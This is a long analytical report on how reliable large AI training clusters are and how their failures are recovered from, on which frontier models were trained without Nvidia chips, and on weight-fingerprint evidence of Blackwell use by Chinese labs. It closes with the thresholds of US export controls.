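Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 is the best-known test of this arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job ran on 16,384 GPUs and had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. That rate includes faults in cables, servers and software, so it doesn't measure how long a single GPU lasts. Meta still kept the job doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

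Later figures vary widely. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, which worked 95 to 97% of the time. They also report one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200s. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The table's last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time between failures. The figure for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server.

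| Job or cluster | Chips | Time between failures | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Microsoft, new accelerators at first | 1,440 or more | 2.7 hours (median) | At least 3,800 |

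Even within Meta, the failure rate per chip varies tenfold, so the age of the equipment and the operator's experience probably matter as much as the brand of chip. The 17 failures on B200s are too few to show whether that generation is less reliable than the H100.

Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour.

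Two Chinese companies report results as good as Meta's. ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept a job on 9,600 GPUs working 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The paper also reports 38,236 explicit failures in that period, or about one every three and a half minutes. That count probably covers many other jobs, because a single job that failed so often could not work 97% of the time. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) from Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI models, reports 98.48% availability on tens of thousands of accelerators.

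### Finding the slow or stuck chip

A chip that slows down can waste more computing time than one that stops, because the job continues and nobody may notice. If one chip in 16,384 runs at 80% of its normal speed and the others wait for it at every step, the cluster does only as much work as it would with about 3,300 fewer chips. The cause can be a worn cable, an overheated chip or another program on the same server. TrainMover cites a study in which such background programs and network problems slowed training by about 35% on average.

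Meta's software finds the slow GPU by comparing how long each GPU spends in a collective exchange. The slow GPU spends the least time there because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. If seven GPUs reach an all-reduce after 10 seconds and the eighth reaches it after 12, the seven each wait 2 seconds. If the exchange itself then takes 1 second, the seven record 3 seconds each and the eighth records 1.

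When a job hangs completely, the software identifies which exchange is blocking the rest and which GPUs have failed to join it. Meta's engineers tested it by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and it found the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Without such a tool, PyTorch can wait half an hour before it reports a failure, which wastes about 8,200 chip-hours on a job with 16,384 chips.

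### Restarting with spares

An operator can keep spare servers ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 60 servers with eight GPUs each and holding back four more. When a server failed, the team swapped in a spare and restarted from the last checkpoint. On a smaller project, restarting can be more manual. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes having to submit a new job by hand after every error, and notes that Slurm can queue the next job in advance to start automatically.

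At Meta's scale, a restart is slow even when spares are ready. NCCL takes about 200 seconds to connect 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, bringing the total restart time to as much as 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves only 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training.

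Meta's solution restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU. The other copies continue training, and the replacement GPUs load the current model from them during a training step. At the end of that step, the returning copy contributes a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum but receives the same update as the others, which leaves every copy with the same parameters. This reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises the working time to 80%.

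NCCL normally requires a full list of participants in advance, so Meta had to write its own all-reduce in which GPUs can leave and rejoin. Meta measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256, and found no significant harm to the finished model in that smaller test.

Large scale-up groups make spares more important. If hardware faults account for 78% of failures, a repair takes three days, and a failure occurs every 50,000 chip-hours, about 0.1% of the chips are out of service at any time. If each failed chip disabled its whole group, the cluster would lose about 1% of its chips with groups of 8, 8% with groups of 72, and 35% with Huawei's groups of 384. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) also finds in simulations that larger groups amplify the effect of failures. The 35% is a worst case, because operators can keep spares inside each group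 or run the group without the failed chip. The software has to support these workarounds, and Huawei has more reason to use them because its groups are so large.

### Errors that nobody sees

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong results. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory, but a damaged arithmetic unit can produce a wrong number without any error message. The next all-reduce adds that number to every chip's gradients, and the next checkpoint may save the damaged model.

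These silent errors are not rare. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one every week or two during the training of Gemini. On the later 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems, including silent errors, caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but some of the investigations took days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million.

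The most reliable test is to run the same calculation twice and compare the results. The software has to add numbers in the same order each time, or ordinary rounding differences would hide the fault. Meta runs a fixed training task on one server at a time, with some fast attention and library settings turned off, and looks for a server whose checkpoint differs from the others. Meituan made all its calculations repeatable and checks for errors during training, at moments when the chips would otherwise be idle.

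Both methods will work on any chip whose kernels can give identical results on repeated runs. In DeepSeek's inference software, the functions for repeatable results worked on Nvidia's chips but not yet on Ascend.

### What is known about Ascend and AMD clusters

There appears to be no independent figure for how often a large Ascend training cluster fails, how long it takes to recover, or what share of the time it works. The most detailed account is *FlashRecovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Huawei and iFLYTEK, a Chinese AI company and Ascend customer. It sorts the failures on a cluster of more than 10,000 Ascend chips by type. Hardware caused 59.6% of them, and more than half of those hardware failures were network faults, so the network caused about 34% of all failures. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 5.3%. The categories differ, so the true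 gap may be smaller. *FlashRecovery* also gives only percentages, not how often the cluster failed.

Zhang and colleagues report that, with PyTorch's default settings, 5,472 Ascend chips took 49 minutes to recover from a failure, with 30 minutes to detect it and 19 to restart. If such a cluster failed once per 50,000 chip-hours, or about every nine hours, it would spend about 9% of its time recovering.

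Their own system runs a small monitoring program alongside each training process, which reports faults within about ten seconds. Healthy servers keep their software loaded while the system replaces the faulty one. The replacement then loads the model from another data-parallel copy, so the job repeats only part of a step. Recovery took about two and a half minutes on 4,800 chips, which would reduce the loss to less than 0.5%.

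However, the engineers caused these faults deliberately. Real faults are often less clear-cut, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their system may be slow to notice a process that has stalled without crashing. The faults Yu described on a single Ascend server, which came and went with the load, would be a harder test.

Huawei's customers have the basic tools for handling failures. *Recovery Time (MindSpore)*, a manual for Huawei's own framework, describes fault detection that is on by default and checkpoints that save in the background. For inference, *P/D-Serve* (2024) uses Huawei's monitoring software to sort faults by severity, so that minor ones do not require replacing a whole server. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports that Huawei at first restarted an entire serving cluster after any failure, but later learned to restart only the part that had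 failed. Failures are easier to handle in serving than in training, because requests can go to other chips.

In *Resilient Large-Scale Training*, AMD engineers Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the existing recovery methods on clusters of AMD GPUs as often "brittle". They added support for TorchFT, PyTorch's own fault-tolerance package, so AMD doesn't have to develop the whole system itself.

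### Nvidia buys the schedulers

Nvidia has bought companies behind both kinds of scheduler. In December 2024, it completed its purchase of Run:ai for a reported $700 million. Run:ai, an Israeli company, made software that shares GPUs among jobs on Kubernetes. ITPro's *software will be made open source in wake of Nvidia acquisition* reports that Nvidia planned to make the code open source so that it could work on more than Nvidia's own GPUs.

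Nvidia has kept the first half of that promise by releasing the KAI Scheduler first and the rest of the platform in October 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. According to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA apre Run:ai, la piattaforma GPU diventa open source*, the part that divides one GPU's memory among several jobs relies on functions in CUDA 13.4. Another chipmaker would have to replace that part, but large training runs don't need it because they use whole GPUs.

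In March 2026 Nvidia also gave the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, the driver that Kubernetes uses to assign Nvidia's GPUs. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the companies working on it with Nvidia. Outsiders now have a say in the driver's development, but it is still a driver for Nvidia's GPUs.

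The purchase of SchedMD, the leading developer of Slurm, caused more worry. Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, and Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral use it for some of their AI work. OpenAI uses a different system. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral".

Deccan Herald's *Nvidia SchedMD Buy* reports that some engineers and executives who use Slurm fear Nvidia will subtly favour its own products, for example by supporting its own new chips before AMD's. They point to Bright Computing, a maker of cluster software that Nvidia bought in 2022. According to industry sources, Bright's software now runs more slowly on other makers' chips unless customers do extra work. Nvidia rejects this and says the software supports nearly any cluster. One engineer suggested comparing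 how quickly Slurm supports AMD's next chips with how quickly it supports Nvidia's InfiniBand products.

These fears are reasonable, but Nvidia probably could not use Slurm to shut out its rivals. It cannot take back versions that are already public, and AMD, Huawei or a national laboratory could add support for other chips without its permission. They would find it harder to replace SchedMD's staff, who know the code best and help hundreds of customers when something breaks. Nvidia could therefore slow its rivals by neglecting support for their chips.

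### How much carries over to another chip

Much of an operator's skill is portable, while the information needed to diagnose a particular chip is not.

| Task | What carries over | What depends on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Queues, reservations and priorities | The driver and the map of the links |
| Checkpoints and spares | Nearly everything | Little beyond the speed of copying |
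| Finding faults | Comparing one chip with the others | Error codes, sensors and records from the communication library |
| Silent errors | Repeating a calculation | Kernels with repeatable results |
| Repair | Isolating a server and testing it again | Firmware fixes and spare parts |

The operators of the 504 B200s could sort all 17 failures by XIDs, Nvidia's numbered error codes. Microsoft's engineers often could not do this with their new accelerators, because some faults had no defined code and new kinds appeared as the hardware and software changed. Operators had to compare logs and measurements from many servers to find the bad one. Nvidia's error codes do not make every fault easy to diagnose, either. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a bug in NCCL 2.27 made failed network cards look like jobs that had stopped responding.

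Microsoft nevertheless cut its average recovery time from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to less than 10 minutes in July, as its engineers wrote an automatic rule for each fault they came to understand. If a job runs for 2.7 hours between failures, a 2.5-hour recovery leaves it idle almost half the time, while a 10-minute recovery leaves it idle about 6% of the time.

Microsoft also reports that the cluster's useful hours rose from 12% to 94% of the total, but this exaggerates the gain in reliability because jobs occupied only 13% of the hours in March, although the chips were available for 86% of them. Repairs still depended on outside servicing of the accelerators, which Microsoft's software could not speed up.

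An experienced operator can thus bring much of its method to a new chip and learn the chip's faults within months, provided it has a large cluster to learn on. *Chameleon* (2025) presents a fault-tolerance system meant to work on both Ascend chips and Nvidia's GPUs, but tests it on only 32 Ascend chips, too few to reveal the faults that appear only among thousands.

The value of this experience depends on how unreliable the new chips are. If restarts were fast, a cluster of 16,384 chips half as reliable as Llama 3's would have a 15% loss, compared with Llama 3's 10%, and its operator could make up the difference by adding about 5% more chips. If the chips were a tenth as reliable as Llama 3's, roughly what Microsoft saw at first, the cluster would fail every 18 minutes, as often as Meta's 100,000 GPUs. Its operator would need recovery methods that Meta needed only at six times the scale.

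## Which large models have been trained without Nvidia chips

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a company can build a leading AI model without Nvidia chips. There is less evidence that Chinese companies have done the same, and it is harder to check because most of the claims come from the companies that made the models.

"Training" can also cover very different amounts of work. In pre-training, a model starts with random parameters and learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which has usually taken most of the computing. In post-training, the developer teaches that model to follow instructions or reason through problems. A company that post-trains an existing model on a new chip has shown much less than one that pre-trains a model on it from scratch.

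### Google, Apple and Anthropic

Google has trained very large models on TPUs since at least 2022. Its PaLM model, from that year, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 TPUs at an MFU of about 46%. For Gemini 2.5, Google's 2025 technical report describes a single training run across several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre. The TPUs were calculating 93.4% of the time. When some chips failed, the software dropped the affected group within tens of seconds and continued at about 97% of full speed, instead of stopping the whole run for ten minutes or more to wait for replacements.

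Unlike most companies, Google designs the chip, the network and the XLA compiler, and its model developers can ask its compiler engineers directly for a fix. Its search, advertising and translation services also guaranteed the TPU heavy use from the beginning, so Google never had to persuade outsiders to test an unfinished product.

Apple pre-trained its server model from scratch on 8,192 of Google's TPUs, using 6.3 trillion tokens, according to its 2024 paper on the models behind Apple Intelligence. Apple did not help design the chip or the compiler, but its engineers wrote their own training software on top of Google's JAX framework. A company outside Google can therefore train a large model on TPUs if it has strong engineers and Google has already built the chip, compiler and framework.

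Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Amazon said the same month that Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Anthropic's engineers write low-level kernels for Trainium and contribute to Amazon's software for it.

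However, *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic does not say which chips trained which model, or how it divides its work among its three chip suppliers. Anthropic's case is good evidence that a leading developer can move a large part of its work off Nvidia, but it does not establish that any particular Claude model was trained without Nvidia's chips. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware.

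A fault that Anthropic described in September 2025 illustrates the skill required. Claude's servers on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The XLA compiler had converted some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, so different operations could produce different top-ranked tokens. Anthropic had worked around a symptom of this fault in December 2024. When its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed another fault, in a fast operation for finding the largest values, which gave wrong answers only for certain batch sizes and settings. They switched to a slower, exact operation and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. This happened in inference, but a customer that trains on a new chip needs the same ability to trace an odd result to the compiler.

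AMD's chips have a shorter record of training large models. In November 2025 the American start-up Zyphra announced that it had pre-trained a mixture-of-experts model entirely on 1,024 of AMD's MI300X chips. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as the largest open models.

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei has trained large models on Ascend chips since at least 2021, when it reported training PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of them. In 2025 it reported pre-training Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 chips, with an MFU of more than 50%. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so training it doesn't involve the irregular traffic between experts.

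Training a mixture-of-experts model is a harder test of the chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes one with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. To fit the model to the chip, the engineers simulated how about 10,000 combinations of layers, matrix sizes and experts would run on the Ascend 910B. The 910B is fast at arithmetic relative to its memory and network bandwidth, so wider matrices, which involve more calculation for each number moved, use it better. The best design had 61 layers and ran nearly 15% faster in the simulation than one with 66 layers and the same width.

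The team then reduced the time chips spent waiting for each other. Like DeepSeek's software for the H800, Huawei's sends tokens first between servers and then among the chips inside each server, while the chips calculate. It also predicts which experts will be busy and moves experts between chips accordingly. To save memory on the chips, it recalculates some activations and temporarily moves others to the servers' ordinary memory. MFU rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000, and training speed rose from 610,000 tokens per second to 1.46 million. That 2.4-fold gain is the product of a factor of about 1.5 from adding chips and 1.6 from using each chip better.

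DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it is nearly the same size as Pangu Ultra MoE. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and Pangu uses 39 billion. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second for each H800. Huawei's figures imply about 240 per Ascend chip, so each H800 processed tokens more than six times as fast.

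The H800's peak speed is roughly three times that of the 910B, and its MFU of about 44% was 1.5 times Huawei's. Together, these two differences explain a factor of about 4.5. The rest probably comes from differences in the models and text length. Most of the gap was therefore due to the slower chip, though better software would also have helped. Huawei later announced an MFU of 41% for the same model on a cluster of about 10,000 chips, which would reduce the H800's lead to a factor of about 4.6.

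Huawei says it trained Pangu Ultra MoE from scratch on about 19 trillion tokens. At 1.46 million tokens per second, that would take about five months, which is long but possible. The company has since published the model's parameters, so outsiders can test how good it is but cannot easily tell which chips it was trained on. In July 2025, an anonymous group publicly argued that the parameters of a smaller Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 too closely for a model trained from scratch. Huawei denied this and said it had developed the model independently on its Ascend chips.

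### Claims by Huawei's customers

Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory also known as Z.ai, is the only notable laboratory that Ríos and colleagues found to disclose using Ascend chips in its training documentation. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes a job advertisement in which Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in early 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, far fewer than Zhipu's leading language models. Zhipu built the larger part of it from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B, so the claim does not cover a full pre-training run from random parameters. For GLM-5, its much larger language model released in February 2026, Zhipu said only that it had used Ascend and other Chinese chips for inference.

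Meituan makes a broader claim for LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", according to Mahadik (2026) in the Indian Express. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, which describes Ascend and several of its rivals. Soha (2026), a Vietnamese news site, describes the chips as Meituan's own. Meituan is the only source for the claim, and without the chip maker's name it is impossible to say whether the model is a success for Huawei.

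Two other companies say they have done full training runs on Ascend. State-owned China Telecom reported pre-training the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2 on 10 trillion tokens. iFLYTEK says it trains its Spark models on Huawei's chips. The United States put iFLYTEK on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2019, so it was less able to keep using Nvidia's chips than most of its competitors.

| Model | Chips | Who attests it | What the claim covers |
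|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (135 billion parameters) | 8,192 Ascends | Huawei | Full pre-training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion) | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei | Full pre-training |
| TeleChat2 (115 billion) | Ascends | China Telecom | Full pre-training |
| GLM-Image (16 billion) | Ascends | Zhipu | Training that began from an existing language model |
| LongCat-2.0 | Maker not named | Meituan | All of the training |

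Huawei also claims that more than 40 large models have been pre-trained on Ascend. The total is weak evidence about the largest models, because it counts a model with 10 billion parameters the same as one with 700 billion. It also doesn't show how many of the developers could have bought Nvidia's chips instead.

### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek did have a choice of chips, and its experience with Huawei's was worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model became famous that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers working at its offices. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources said the problems were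 the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between chips and inferior software. All three could have contributed to the problems. The account relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not published an explanation of what went wrong. The attempt also came before the Ascend 950 and the software DeepSeek released for it in September 2026.

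DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that the company trained V4 on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. In February, however, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model.

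### How a model's parameters can reveal a chip

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that such traces had survived. His study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, examined the published parameters, or weights, of models from several Chinese companies.

The method relies on how software generates a model's random starting values. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch splits this work among as many threads as the chip can run at once. Each thread generates its own sequence and places its numbers at regular intervals in the matrix of starting values.

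Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If there are 48 threads, one thread's numbers fill positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, the same numbers fill positions 1, 41 and 81. The spacing therefore reveals the number of threads, which depends on the number of processor cores in the chip.

Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 generation, have 132 such cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. At 2,048 threads per core, the spacing in a large matrix is 270,336 positions on a Hopper chip, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200.

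Training overwrites nearly all of a model's starting values, but it can leave some unchanged. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve rows for tokens that never occur in the training text. Those rows receive no error signal, so they can keep their exact starting values. Other parts of the model may keep only a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

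DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some will match well by chance. He calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models that pointed to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. He also checked the seeds and layouts he found against weights he had left out of the search.

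The most convincing tests used real chips. DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 with the seed he had recovered for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 445 of the 469 rows he had selected matched bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that another 16 rows were closely correlated and that training had partly changed the last eight. An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had said it trained on H800s, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Both models used the same seed, so the seed cannot explain the difference.

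DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. With only 24 models, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. The exact matches on real chips are much stronger evidence that the method works.

### The six models that match Blackwell

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Tested on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
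| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | No |

Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper. The six models probably represent five large training runs, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by post-training K3.

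In March 2025 Ant Group's engineers reported that they had cut the cost of training a 290-billion-parameter model by about 20% by using less powerful accelerators, which Bloomberg reported included Chinese chips. Even so, the fingerprint of Ling-3.1-flash suggests that Ant kept using Nvidia chips.

The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun have the fingerprint of Nvidia's Hopper chips. This shows that the companies used Nvidia chips, but not whether they used a version they could buy legally, because the H100, H800 and H200 share a fingerprint, as Mahadik notes. Zhipu advertises an image model trained on Chinese chips, but its language models have the Hopper fingerprint.

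### What the fingerprints do not establish

A fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that created a model's starting values. In principle, a company could create those values on one Nvidia server and then copy them to thousands of Ascend chips for training. This seems unlikely, because training software commonly has each chip create the starting values for its own share of the model, and a company that had successfully moved training to Ascend would have little reason to create them elsewhere. But different stages of training can use different hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

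An AMD chip could leave the same pattern. The MI300X has 304 cores, and it reproduced the Blackwell layouts when DePue switched off all but 148 or 152 of them. He ruled out AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD's and Nvidia's chips round some of the starting values differently. Of the 377 surviving values that differed between the two makes, 363 matched Nvidia's version and none matched AMD's. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since a company would have had to disable about half the cores on every chip for no obvious reason.

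The weights also contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or whether anybody broke the law. A Chinese company could have rented them in another country, which US rules did not generally prohibit when these models were trained. The study says its findings leave these questions open, although many headlines presented it as proof that the companies had trained on banned chips.

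The weights also can't show how many chips a company used. DePue estimated this by dividing the arithmetic each model needed by the amount one Blackwell could do in an assumed time, at 35% of its rated speed. If the run lasted twice as long as he assumed, half as many chips would have been enough. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash he estimated 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs for six to eight weeks, but his full range is 250 to 4,500. iXBT gives 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the revised version of the study expresses no confidence in these counts. The counts indicate little more than that the two largest runs probably needed thousands of chips rather than hundreds.

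The results had received little independent checking by mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed them, but he did not name the researchers. Soha reports that DePue's public code included data for only five sets of weights, and not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. He also reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real GPUs. According to Kasanmascheff, reviewers could request the scripts and test results. The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four companies.

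The method works only on published weights that still carry a pattern from a GPU, so the absence of a pattern is not evidence that a company trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek might have created that model's starting values on another kind of chip, on an ordinary processor, or with different software, or it might have removed the traces.

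### How little developers disclose

Developers could settle most of these questions by naming their chips, but many do not. In a survey for Hugging Face, Ríos and colleagues looked for signs of training hardware in the descriptions, code and papers of the site's roughly 4,000 most downloaded models, and found none for at least 40% of them. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones.

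Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581, or about 41%, showed signs of Nvidia's chips. This figure may be too high, because the survey counts a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, and a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. Most of the models are also much smaller than those of the leading laboratories, so the survey is better evidence of what developers disclose than of which chips can support a very large training run.

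Chinese companies may attract American investigators if they name a restricted Nvidia product, and may annoy officials in Beijing if they admit that Ascend did not work for them. Both risks give them reason to stay silent, so public accounts probably overrepresent success on Ascend.

### Software, speed and supply

Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. This may be because Huawei's software is still too difficult or unreliable for training, or because its chips are too slow and scarce.

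Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that it takes about 4.5 to 5.1 chips from the Ascend 950 series to match the speed of one Blackwell, and reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, put the number at about four. If Moonshot did use 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, it would have needed 20,000 to 23,000 Ascend 950s to finish in the same time, even with equally good software. That is more than twice as many chips as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra.

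A cluster of that size also needs more capable software. If both kinds of chip failed once per 50,000 chip-hours, the 4,500 Blackwells would have a failure about every 11 hours and the 23,000 Ascends about every 2 hours. Slow chips therefore turn a moderately difficult networking and recovery problem into a very difficult one, so the two explanations cannot be fully separated.

Supply is tight, but it probably would not prevent every large training run. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Even so, 23,000 chips would be about 3% of the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. One company could get that many if Huawei or the government gave it priority. It would be much harder for five or six laboratories to do so at once while cloud companies were buying the same chips for inference.

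A company that owned both Nvidia and Huawei chips would have reason to train on Nvidia's even if Huawei's software were perfect. In DeepSeek's live service, a Huawei Ascend 950DT earned about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed rival chip, presumably an Nvidia Blackwell. Arithmetic speed matters more in training, so the ratio there is likely to be closer to the 20 to 25% implied by the chips' peak speeds. The company therefore loses less by using its Ascends for inference and saving its Nvidia chips for training. Chinese companies usually divide the work this way, but that is weak evidence that Ascend chips cannot train large models.

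DeepSeek's failed run is better evidence that software and reliability have mattered. The company had the chips, official encouragement and Huawei engineers on site. A slow chip makes a training run take longer but does not normally make it fail. The signs that Alibaba and Tencent used Hopper chips are weaker evidence of the same thing. On paper, about 1.3 Ascend 910Cs match one H100, so speed alone would not have kept either company from switching. This evidence is weak because both companies already owned many Hopper chips and had software that worked on them.

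Software and stability were probably the main obstacle for DeepSeek in 2025. For the largest runs of 2026, the speed and number of available chips may well matter more, because Huawei's own models suggest that an expert team can solve the software problems at the scale of 6,000 to 10,000 chips. The strongest evidence that other companies can do the same would come from a laboratory that could have used Blackwells but pre-trained a frontier model on Ascend 950s, and published the run's failures and chip utilization. No Chinese laboratory appears to have released such an account.

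## What US export rules restrict, and what they leave open

Chinese laboratories have continued to train models on Nvidia's chips, so the effect of the export controls depends on which of those chips they can still buy or rent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. Most require the supplier to get a licence, and BIS announces in advance whether it will normally refuse applications or decide case by case. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with certain American technology or equipment.

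### Speed, links and density

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a total link speed of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

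Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia could escape the rule by slowing only the links, so it cut them to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then slowed the H100's links to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. Both modified chips kept their full arithmetic speed for AI.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure:

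$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

The density threshold stops designers from avoiding the licence requirement by splitting a large chip into several small ones that each score under 4,800. BIS also requires a licence for chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would score just under 4,000, but it would still need a licence because its density would remain 19.4. A lower tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

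Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

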